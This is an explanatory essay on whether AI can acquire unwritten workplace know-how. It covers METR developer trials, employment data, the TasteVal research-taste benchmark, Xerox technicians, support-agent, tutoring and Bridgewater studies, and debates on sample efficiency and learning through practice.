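Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons and found some evidence for five, including undocumented knowledge of the code. One developer explained that he knew what data the program would have to handle but "the model doesn't know the data". The model also lacked the information that one line had to stay because of an odd case involving compatibility with older versions. A repository contains the line but may not record why it is needed. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't edit the code in the right place.

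Models were more useful for information that was written down but new to the developer. One developer said that a task using an unfamiliar tool would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from a model that his own project already contained a function he needed.

This suggests that unwritten knowledge matters, but the trial didn't measure how much of the slowdown it caused. The other four likely causes were the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the work, the size of the projects and the models' unreliability. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and some of the rejected ones were probably just bad code.

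The slowdown doesn't seem to have lasted. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

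Technical workers in a later survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made them about three times as fast. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates, and METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided both problems by giving everyone the same job of making a training program run faster and randomly assigning them one of two models. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But this job has a clear score and requires little inside knowledge of a large project, so the result is weak evidence on whether newer models are better than older ones at working without that knowledge.

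Programmers probably haven't started documenting everything they know, so the change since early 2025 must have another cause. Newer models may infer more from the code, or they may save so much time elsewhere that the missing knowledge matters less. METR's results can't distinguish these possibilities. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study, in which developers using AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. Something other than writing code evidently held them back, and it may have included deciding what to build.

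### Book-learning and experience in the job market

If models learn mainly from what people have written, they should compete most with workers who have little knowledge beyond that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect in payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of each one's tasks language models could affect.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring rather than increased dismissals, and it remained when the researchers excluded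 computer occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conjectured that this happens because AI replaces codified knowledge, the "book-learning" of formal education, but may be less able to replace tacit knowledge, the "idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience" (original 2025 wording, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge, while her manager also has tacit knowledge.

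The 2026 revision adds a simple test of the conjecture. The researchers scored each occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the education it requires, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the required experience and on-the-job training. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with more tacit knowledge. When the researchers controlled for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the result for older workers held, but the result for young workers was no longer statistically significant.

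The years of experience a job requires are a poor measure of whether its knowledge can be written down. An employer may ask for five years' experience even if a good manual could teach the job in one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that AI is taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that companies used to give to beginners. This is close to the explanation that models mastered programming early because its results can be checked, and it would produce much the same employment figures.

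It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* states that no definitive answer is possible yet. Its estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 percentage points after adjusting for education. Exposed and unexposed occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

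Wages provide a separate test. Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, measured how much more experienced workers earn than beginners in 205 occupations. The difference was below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers, with a median of 40%. Where experience brought no extra pay, each standard deviation of exposure to AI went with wage growth 0.28 percentage points slower. Where experience paid very well, greater exposure went with wage growth about 0.2 points faster. The direction fits the conjecture, but the effects are small, and experienced lawyers may earn more partly because they have more clients, not only more tacit knowledge.

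### Choosing the next experiment

Deciding which experiment to run is a standard example of tacit skill. Researchers usually learn it by working with better researchers, and journals publish few failed experiments. By October 2026, however, a model had outperformed human experts on a test of this skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

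The test has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for pretraining or modelling people's preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks and kept them private so that no model could have read the answers. The expert or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI programmer, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The expert or model then chooses the next experiment, and continues for up to 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip. Programming skill therefore has little effect on the comparison.

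At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They measured how much computing the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert's best result took 40 hours and a model matched it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, but its advantage was almost the same when all comparisons used only the other seven. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

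This is the strongest evidence against the view that models are limited to skills that people have written down. The leading models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the improvement may have come from general progress rather than from training on this skill. That would count against the prediction in *Training AI will take longer than you think* that AI will have to master one field of expertise at a time.

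The checking explanation fits the result better. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with a fast and reliable score, usually available within ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts had worked with the score. But it is about what one would expect if models depend heavily on feedback about how well they are doing.

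The models' experiments were also not very original. None of the 540 submissions sampled had a major component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so originality doesn't explain who won, and the test provides little evidence about the ability to invent a new method. The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The best of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, even though repeating runs is standard advice in statistics textbooks.

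The experts may also have been at a disadvantage because they could not see the programmer's code. A researcher who normally writes her own code may notice things in it that never reach a report. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this separation made almost no difference to a model, but they did not check whether it held back people.

TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve, but deciding which problems are worth solving is a large part of scientific judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that scientists went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human community. They often chose similar problems but much less often the same concrete approaches. Scientists don't always choose the best approach, though, so a different proposal isn't necessarily worse. Experts also often disagree about proposals. Anthropic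 built a set of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research and estimated that a human researcher would agree with the set's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Evidence from real AI research has a similar limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

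Opus 5.5 did much worse on the laboratory decisions in *LabBench*, where it had only one try at each, than in TasteVal, where it could try something, see the score within minutes and try again. A biologist may have to wait days to find out whether an experiment worked.

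## Can workplace know-how be captured from what people do?

Most office work leaves no public record, but chat logs, emails and edited documents capture much of it privately, and employers could record more. Such records may not contain what experienced staff know. Xerox ran into this problem in the 1980s, when its photocopiers kept failing in ways its manuals didn't cover.

### The photocopier technicians

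Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, took the training course for the company's repair technicians and then went with them on their calls. He found that they often had to abandon the manual, although they were supposed to repair a machine by looking up its error code there and following the instructions.

One machine he watched them repair had never worked properly and showed a different error code each time it failed (Brown and Duguid, *Balancing Act*, 2000). Replacing the parts the manual listed for each code did not help. The technician called in a specialist, who was just as baffled. The two spent the afternoon running the machine until it crashed, noting its state, and telling each other stories about similar machines. Late in the day, they found a single explanation that fitted the crashes and the stories, and worked out the repair. They could have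 replaced the machine, but that would have cost Xerox money and damaged their own standing in the company, according to an earlier account quoted in *Transforming Capabilities* (Doty, 2003).

In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand retells one of the technicians' stories. After Xerox introduced a new circuit board, a short circuit in a part called a dicorotron made the copier shut down and display the code E053. The manual's list of components to replace for E053 didn't include the dicorotron. If a technician ran the machine to failure enough times, it occasionally showed a second code, F066, and the entry for F066 led straight to the dicorotrons. One technician and his colleague took four hours to discover this, and the story he later told the others takes about a minute.

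The dicorotron story is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since anyone who knew it could put it into words. The manual could not have included it, because the fault appeared only after the manual was finished. Other parts of the job were harder to write down. Technicians looked through the bin for spoiled copies and worked out what connected them. They also knew each machine's peculiarities and taught its users how to describe a fault. Users' mistakes caused about half of the problems.

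Xerox later built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians submitted and other technicians and engineers checked. By 2000 it held about 30,000 records. Brown and Duguid describe an engineer in Brazil who was about to replace a machine, at a cost of roughly $40,000, when he found a tip from Montreal and replaced a 50-cent fuse instead. They cite an estimate that Eureka had saved $100 million, although Brown, as Xerox's chief scientist, was not a neutral judge.

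Cox (2007) argues in *Reproducing Knowledge* that a lot was lost when stories became database entries. Orr's technicians told stories together to reach a diagnosis, and the stories were about customers and particular machines as well as faults. A Eureka entry lists a problem, its cause and its solution. That would be enough for the dicorotron, but it would teach a technician little about diagnosing a fault nobody had seen before. A recording of the two men's afternoon might be more useful for training a model than the tip they produced, because it would include their wrong guesses and their reasons for dropping each one.

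### Learning from support agents' chats

Eureka depended on technicians noticing that they knew something worth sharing. Customer support chat software saves every conversation automatically. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with a large company's software.

The company gave many of these agents an AI assistant, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. The assistant's developer had trained one of OpenAI's GPT models on past chats. Each chat had labels showing whether the agent had solved the problem, how long this took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. The assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents, and agents could ignore it.

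Agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents gained 34%, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Experienced and highly skilled agents gained very little. In the final version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) put the average gain at 15% and found that the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly.

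Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. Top agents, for example, often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis. This takes longer at first but saves them from solving the wrong problem. Three findings support this interpretation:

- Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more.
- Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones.
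- When the assistant was out of service, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had probably learned something from it.

Each finding has another possible explanation. Agents who follow advice closely may be more motivated to improve in general. The assistant also improved agents' English, which could have made their writing more alike. It found technical documents for them too, which would help beginners most even if the assistant had learned nothing from top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence on this point suggestive, which seems right. A stronger test would compare two assistants, only one of which had learned from chats that identified the top performers.

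The company also didn't assign the assistant at random, except in a small pilot. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The support agents who started with the lowest customer ratings improved their ratings the most.

The gains in the American company were largest for moderately rare problems, which most agents had seldom met but which appeared in the saved chats often enough for the assistant to learn from. When the assistant had too few examples of a problem, it made no suggestion. It would probably have made none for the photocopier with the contradictory error codes.

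### What a model found in tutors' replies

The support study can't show whether the model learned anything the best agents couldn't have explained themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing advice that expert mathematics tutors gave in interviews with advice that a language model inferred from experts' replies to pupils.

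They used 700 real tutoring conversations, collected earlier by Wang and colleagues, with American children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2, and came with both the original reply from a novice tutor and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors, in the same kind of structured interview as in the study of surgeons, and had turned their answers into a three-step procedure.

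Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations with both replies and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It wrote eight steps. They recruited 500 people who had never tutored mathematics and kept the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. Each person saw three examples of expert replies, read one of four sets of steps or no steps, and replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's score for the same mistake.

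| Steps the novices read | Average gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Inferred by GPT-4o from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Articulated by experts in interviews | 0.43 |
| Inferred by GPT-4o from conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices who read the eight inferred steps scored 0.517 points closer to the experts than novices who read the experts' own steps. They scored slightly higher than the experts, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that they were as good.

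Most of this advantage came from caring scores, which the inferred steps improved by 0.818 points more than the experts' steps did. The overall score is an average, so the advantage in usefulness must have been only about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain in caring fairly clearly came from GPT-4o's steps, which told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. About 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts had also put this part of their skill into words, but they listed encouragement as only one of ten options, and the novices overlooked it.

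Public advice on encouraging pupils is also easy to find. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using different kinds of guidance. Tips from two American colleges' websites on correcting students worked about as well overall as the steps GPT-4o had inferred from the conversations. Replies based on the tips scored at least as well for caring, but those based on the inferred steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness. So the conversations mainly added warmth compared with the interviews, and better help with the mathematics compared with the websites. A novice who read both the experts' steps and the websites might have done as well as one who read the inferred steps, but Cho and colleagues didn't test this.

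The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4o was judging replies that followed its own advice. Cho and colleagues asked eight people with an average of almost three years' tutoring experience to rate 40 replies. The tutors' ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. GPT-4o's scores are therefore less reliable for usefulness, which presumably matters more than caring to a child who can't do the sum. Grok, a different company's model, gave results similar to GPT-4o's. Cho and colleagues did not measure whether children learned more.

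The study still provides some evidence that the replies contained know-how that a model could put into words. The success of GPT-4o's steps can't be explained only by their being more detailed than the experts'. When GPT-4o wrote nine steps without seeing the conversations, novices did no better than with the experts' three. A few conversations were not enough to produce good steps, but beyond a certain number, adding more made little difference. In the chick-sexing experiment, psychologists similarly found words for a skill that the professionals had not explained. The method needs a capable model, though. When Cho and colleagues repeated the test of written replies with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the steps it inferred worked less well than the experts' own.

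### Training a model on investors' judgements

A company can also train a model directly on its experts' decisions, without asking the experts to explain them. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how the investment firm did this in 2026 for six routine tasks. These included judging whether a news article would matter to a senior investor and finding where the standard legal text at the end of an email began. Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. For example, they considered an article about President Trump's threat of new tariffs on China relevant, but not one about his claim to Greenland.

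Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company whose software Bridgewater used, gives results for each stage of training in its version of the report. Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading models, told only what the task was | About 50% |
| Leading models with instructions from Bridgewater's experts | Mid-70s |
| Best leading model tested | 78.2% |
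| Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model with public weights, before training | 44.8% |
| The same model after basic training on the tasks | 73.5% |
| The same model after improved training | 84.7% |

The experts' know-how was easier to express than the comparison between 50% and 85% suggests, since written instructions alone added about 25 points. Models did better when the instructions let them label some stories "relevant but uninteresting". For instance, a small company's first sale of shares is relevant to finance but of little interest to Bridgewater, which bets on whole economies. The investors could easily state this distinction once they saw the need for it.

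The trained model then beat the best leading model by 6.5 points, making about 30% fewer mistakes at less than a tenth of the cost. Bridgewater argues that instructions convey only what an expert can put into words, while training lets the model develop its own judgement. This may explain part of the gap. But the training method also mattered a lot, since removing any one of its three main improvements cut accuracy to between 72% and 75%. Someone who studied the leading models' remaining mistakes might also have written better instructions, although software for improving instructions automatically did not help.

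Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts to save its experts' time. Many were wrong, and a model trained on them performed poorly. The firm then asked its experts to check only the examples where this model disagreed with its training labels. This is sensible, but it will miss any error that the non-experts made consistently, because the model will have learned it too.

The figures come from the companies' own evaluation, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. The newest leading model Bridgewater names is GPT-5.4, and much stronger ones have come out since. But the firm saw little improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and greater general ability would not give a model information about what one firm's investors find interesting.

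### Demonstrations, recordings, interviews and instructions

Companies now collect know-how in several other ways, and each leaves something out.

AI companies pay professionals to perform tasks, write model answers and grade a model's attempts, often through intermediaries such as Mercor. An accountant might close the books of an invented company while explaining what she is doing. This produces a complete record of the work, and the buyer can choose tasks that models currently fail. But an invented company has no difficult suppliers or forgetful colleagues, and an accountant who knows that someone will grade her work may follow the textbook more closely than usual. Her commentary may also leave out many of the steps, as the surgeons' explanations did.

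Records of how people deal with setbacks may be especially valuable. In *Automation's appetite for human traces*, Oderinwale imagines an engineer whose program collects new apartment listings from a website. One day the site blocks the program for making too many requests, so it finds nothing, but it reports no error. A model trained only on finished code may start rewriting the program, even though it isn't broken, while a model trained on engineers' behaviour might slow the requests down and check that listings reappear.

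Software that records screens and keystrokes captures real work, including hesitations and corrections, and takes none of the worker's time. Oderinwale identifies two difficulties: the recording has to be detailed enough to preserve the context but not so detailed that individual keystrokes obscure it, and something has to infer what the person was trying to do. Suppose an accountant opens last March's ledger and then changes a figure in this month's. The recording shows both actions, but not that she remembered a supplier who tends to bill twice. If she checks an invoice by eye and correctly leaves it alone, there may be nothing to record. The recording would also miss a question she asked the person at the next desk.

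An AI interviewer could ask employees what they know. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that finds out what a company's data table means by questioning employees one at a time. After each answer, the agent updates its description of the table, scores it, looks for gaps, and decides whether to ask another question or try somebody else. When an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent questions that colleague next. In 864 simulated searches, it recovered the full description 94.9% of the time. It could do so without reaching the only specialist, by combining what other employees had learned.

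However, the employees were also language models, and the researchers had given them the facts in words. The simulations therefore test whether an agent can find out who knows something, which is a real problem in large companies. Doty cites a 1994 study by Gabriel Szulanski, which found that good practices took an average of 27 months to spread within an organisation, partly because people didn't know what their colleagues knew or needed. But the simulations don't test whether an agent can help an expert describe a habit she has never noticed. Real employees may also be busy, mistaken or unwilling to help.

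The easiest method is to write an instruction file, a document that an AI agent reads before it starts work. It might tell the agent to reconcile the bank account first and to watch for the supplier who bills twice. A programmer could use one to explain why an odd line of code has to stay. People can read the file and correct it the same day. But like Xerox's manuals, it contains only what somebody has managed to put into words, and it goes out of date.

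The experiments at Bridgewater and with the tutors measured how much written guidance helps a model, though they did not test instruction files specifically. At Bridgewater, the guidance raised accuracy from about 50% to the mid-70s. When GPT-4o replied to the pupils itself, its scores rose by 0.47 points with the experts' steps and by 0.72 with the steps inferred from conversations. The content of the guidance mattered, since advice on correcting foreign students' essays helped less than the inferred steps.

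Instruction files also make it more worthwhile to write know-how down. A village bakery has too few readers to justify a handbook, but an agent may read the same file thousands of times a year. If agents become common, companies will probably document a lot of know-how that didn't seem worth recording before.

### Why workers and firms may hold back

Early in the 20th century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto American factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record what workers knew. Employers then used the results to tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers hated losing control of their work, and some went on strike. In her Financial Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Sarah O'Connor compares this with training workplace AI. She argues that a stopwatch is not enough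 to capture professional judgement, so employers will need their staff's consent and active help. This should give experienced workers more bargaining power than they expect, and companies whose staff don't trust them will struggle.

This argument fits Bridgewater, where investors had to correct the labels themselves, but not the support agents, whose company already had their chats. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, firms generally don't pay top workers for what they contribute to such training data. The agents' bonuses depended on their performance relative to one another, so an agent whose habits the assistant passed on may have helped her colleagues overtake her. Workers probably have much more power to refuse when their ordinary work leaves no usable record.

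Workers' bargaining power also depends on how many other people have the same skill. If thousands of accountants know how to close a set of books, an AI company needs to persuade only a few of them, and an accountant who refuses loses the fee without protecting her job. A union could change this by bargaining for all of them, and O'Connor reports that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use their members' leverage. An accountant who alone understands her company's suppliers is in a stronger position, but few other buyers would want what she knows.

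Workers can also cooperate without telling everything, as the laser builders did with their visitors. An employer may find this hard to detect because it doesn't have the know-how itself. Xerox's technicians, however, shared their tips without payment. The company offered to pay, but the technicians who helped design Eureka preferred to have their names attached, partly because they thought payment would encourage a lot of poor tips. At one meeting, colleagues gave a technician a standing ovation for his tips. But tips in Eureka made other technicians better at their jobs, and people may be less willing to share what they know with a system that could replace them.

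A company that already has its workers' data may still need their goodwill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that without top workers' contributions, AI systems may become less effective at learning to solve new problems. If the best support agents stop looking for better methods because they gain nothing from finding them, the saved chats will gradually go out of date.

Firms have similar reasons to withhold data from AI laboratories. Bridgewater says that when every investor has the same public information, an advantage has to come from judgement. If its judgement became part of a model that any competitor could rent, the advantage would disappear. By training an open-weight model, the firm could use its experts' know-how without adding it to a leading laboratory's product. If other firms do the same, much know-how may end up in private models and never reach general ones.

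Privacy is a further obstacle. Oderinwale describes a lawsuit alleging that the note-taking service Otter.ai recorded people who weren't its users and trained on their conversations without consent. A second lawsuit accuses the design company Figma of using customers' work for training without properly asking them. Large companies are unlikely to give an AI tool access to their records if they expect similar problems.

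Yet AI companies also collect much know-how from people using their products. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, has trained its own models on how developers respond to its suggestions. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on users' conversations unless they opted out. An accountant who corrects a chatbot's mistake about a supplier who bills twice may therefore be giving an AI company know-how that her employer would have refused to sell.

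## Could AI systems learn the rest through practice?

People acquire most unwritten skills by trying, failing and being corrected. An apprentice baker makes a dense loaf, the baker feels her next batch of dough and tells her to keep kneading, and after a few months she rarely needs to be told. If an AI system could learn this way, it would matter much less that nobody had written the skill down or that a company kept its records private.

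In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, propose that AI should learn mainly from what happens when it acts. Their agents would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation, and would be scored on the results of their actions. Silver and Sutton hope to go well beyond human ability, but the same approach might also recover skills that people already have.

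Experts often score a model's answer just by reading it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and point out that it stops a model from discovering any method the expert doesn't appreciate. If the answer is a cake recipe, they would rather have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted. This kind of feedback suits unwritten skill because people who can't explain what makes a cake good can still recognise a good one. Their judgement also draws on the shared standards that Collins counts as collective knowledge.

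Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. But they admit that earlier systems of this kind, which mastered games with exact rules and scores, never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world.

### Learning from a score

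Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to repair a faulty database query, and four of them work. If a working repair scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. GRPO, a common training method, uses these differences to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, without anyone having to say what the successful attempts had in common. If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

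A score also provides very little information. The result of an attempt that succeeds with probability p carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which is one bit when p is 50% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on long problems, so they gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. The apprentice learns much more from a failed loaf, because she can see that the crust is pale and the middle is wet, and the baker may tell her that the oven was too cool.

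### Patel's million-fold gap

How much practice a system would need depends on its sample efficiency, or how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argued that leading models need close to a million times more data than people do. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions.

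The human figure is about right. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, by age 18. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 reply to arguments like Patel's, lists published training sets of 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which are about 54,000 to 143,000 times as large. The gap is enormous, but a million-fold is the top of the range, because it would require 280 trillion tokens, nearly the entire effective stock of public text.

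Patel also compares how people and AI systems learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. He says that even if her first 16 years count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. *Dissolving* reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 4,300 times as many hours. Waymo's 200 million miles would take only about 85 times as many, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

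### Evolution, the senses and larger models

One objection is that people begin life with the results of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion letters take two bits each, so it is about a quarter of that. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his guess for today's leading models, would fill about 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

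Genes can't specify the brain's connections one by one, but a short description can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as Polanyi's formula might for a robot learning to ride a bicycle. A foal can walk within hours of birth, though its genome is about as small as a person's. Patel himself thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, so he concedes much of the objection.

*Dissolving* describes an experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues that suggests how much people depend on prior knowledge, whether inherited or learned. Players finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised its objects, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder, players took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random.

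Patel's better reply is that models still need a lot of data after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have.

Another objection is that his count leaves out most of what people see, hear and feel. *Dissolving* estimates that the eyes send about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits to the brain by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel's own estimate for all the senses is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than a model gets. The estimates differ so much because it is unclear how to count a child looking at the same wall for an hour. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls the raw rate meaningless for this reason.

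Patel adds that people who are blind or deaf miss much of this sensory data and are just as intelligent. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point in a comment on *Dissolving*, and recalls that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. The intelligence of blind people is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on the amount of sensory data. It is weaker evidence about manual skill, because a blind baker still has all the touch and movement that kneading requires.

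A third objection is that larger models need less data, and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections. Patel answers with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants. When developers divide their computing power optimally between model size and data, the parameter term is β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without increasing the error. It would therefore need (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data. With the study's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this is about 8.5, close to the factor of ten that Patel gives.

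The calculation is sound, but it concerns predicting text. Commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that people are far worse than models at this, and that a small reduction in error might greatly improve a model's ability to learn other things. The formula doesn't predict how many loaves a very large model would have to bake to learn baking.

### Learning within a prompt

Patel compares a person's upbringing with a model's pretraining, but it may be fairer to compare how each learns something new afterwards. *Dissolving* notes that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the instructions once. Its weights don't change, but the text in its prompt affects everything it computes next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites experiments in which models learned an unknown language from a book, and concludes that in like-for-like comparisons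 networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do.

This objection works well against the million-fold figure, but less well against Patel's doubts about whole jobs. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once, then writes notes for the next. He argues that no notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt, however long the series.

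*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares models to people with amnesia, because they lose whatever they learn in a conversation when it ends. A model with a notes file is in some ways the opposite of the amnesic patient H.M., who kept his skill at mirror drawing but forgot the practice sessions. The model has a record of its sessions, but practice has not changed its network. This would be a serious handicap in learning the saxophone, but it may be a minor one in office work, where much of what a newcomer lacks is information, such as which supplier bills twice.

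### Did experts' data drive the progress?

Patel thinks much of the recent improvement in models came from the experts whom AI companies pay for training data, which would explain how models improved even if they learn so inefficiently. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled *Ryan Greenblatt*. He thinks progress would have been much the same without the last two doublings of expert data. In his view, practice tasks are much better than in 2024 mainly because developers know what to build and use AI to build it.

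Greenblatt guesses that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. Both could be right, because Greenblatt is asking what would happen with a quarter as much expert data and Patel is asking about having almost none. Patel's question matters more for unwritten skills, since many trades have supplied almost no data so far.

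Greenblatt proposes training models to learn such trades on the job. Developers would give a model a huge variety of practice tasks in which it had to work out an unfamiliar situation and adapt quickly. He thinks the resulting model could learn to be an engineer at a chip factory that appeared nowhere in its training. He says models can already learn as much about a large body of code in an hour as a person might in a few weeks, though not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years.

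### Reed's case for deployment

Reed thinks efficient learning doesn't help where there is no data, and he doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He therefore expects AI to master most work only after companies use it throughout the economy, which will be slow and expensive.

Taken literally, Reed's point about missing data applies only before the first attempt. Suppose a bakery chain lets an AI-controlled machine make 5,000 test loaves a day. Starting with no data, a learner that needs 10 million loaves would take five and a half years, while one that needs 50,000 would take ten days. A more sample-efficient learner would still need real loaves, but it could be deployed far sooner than Reed expects.

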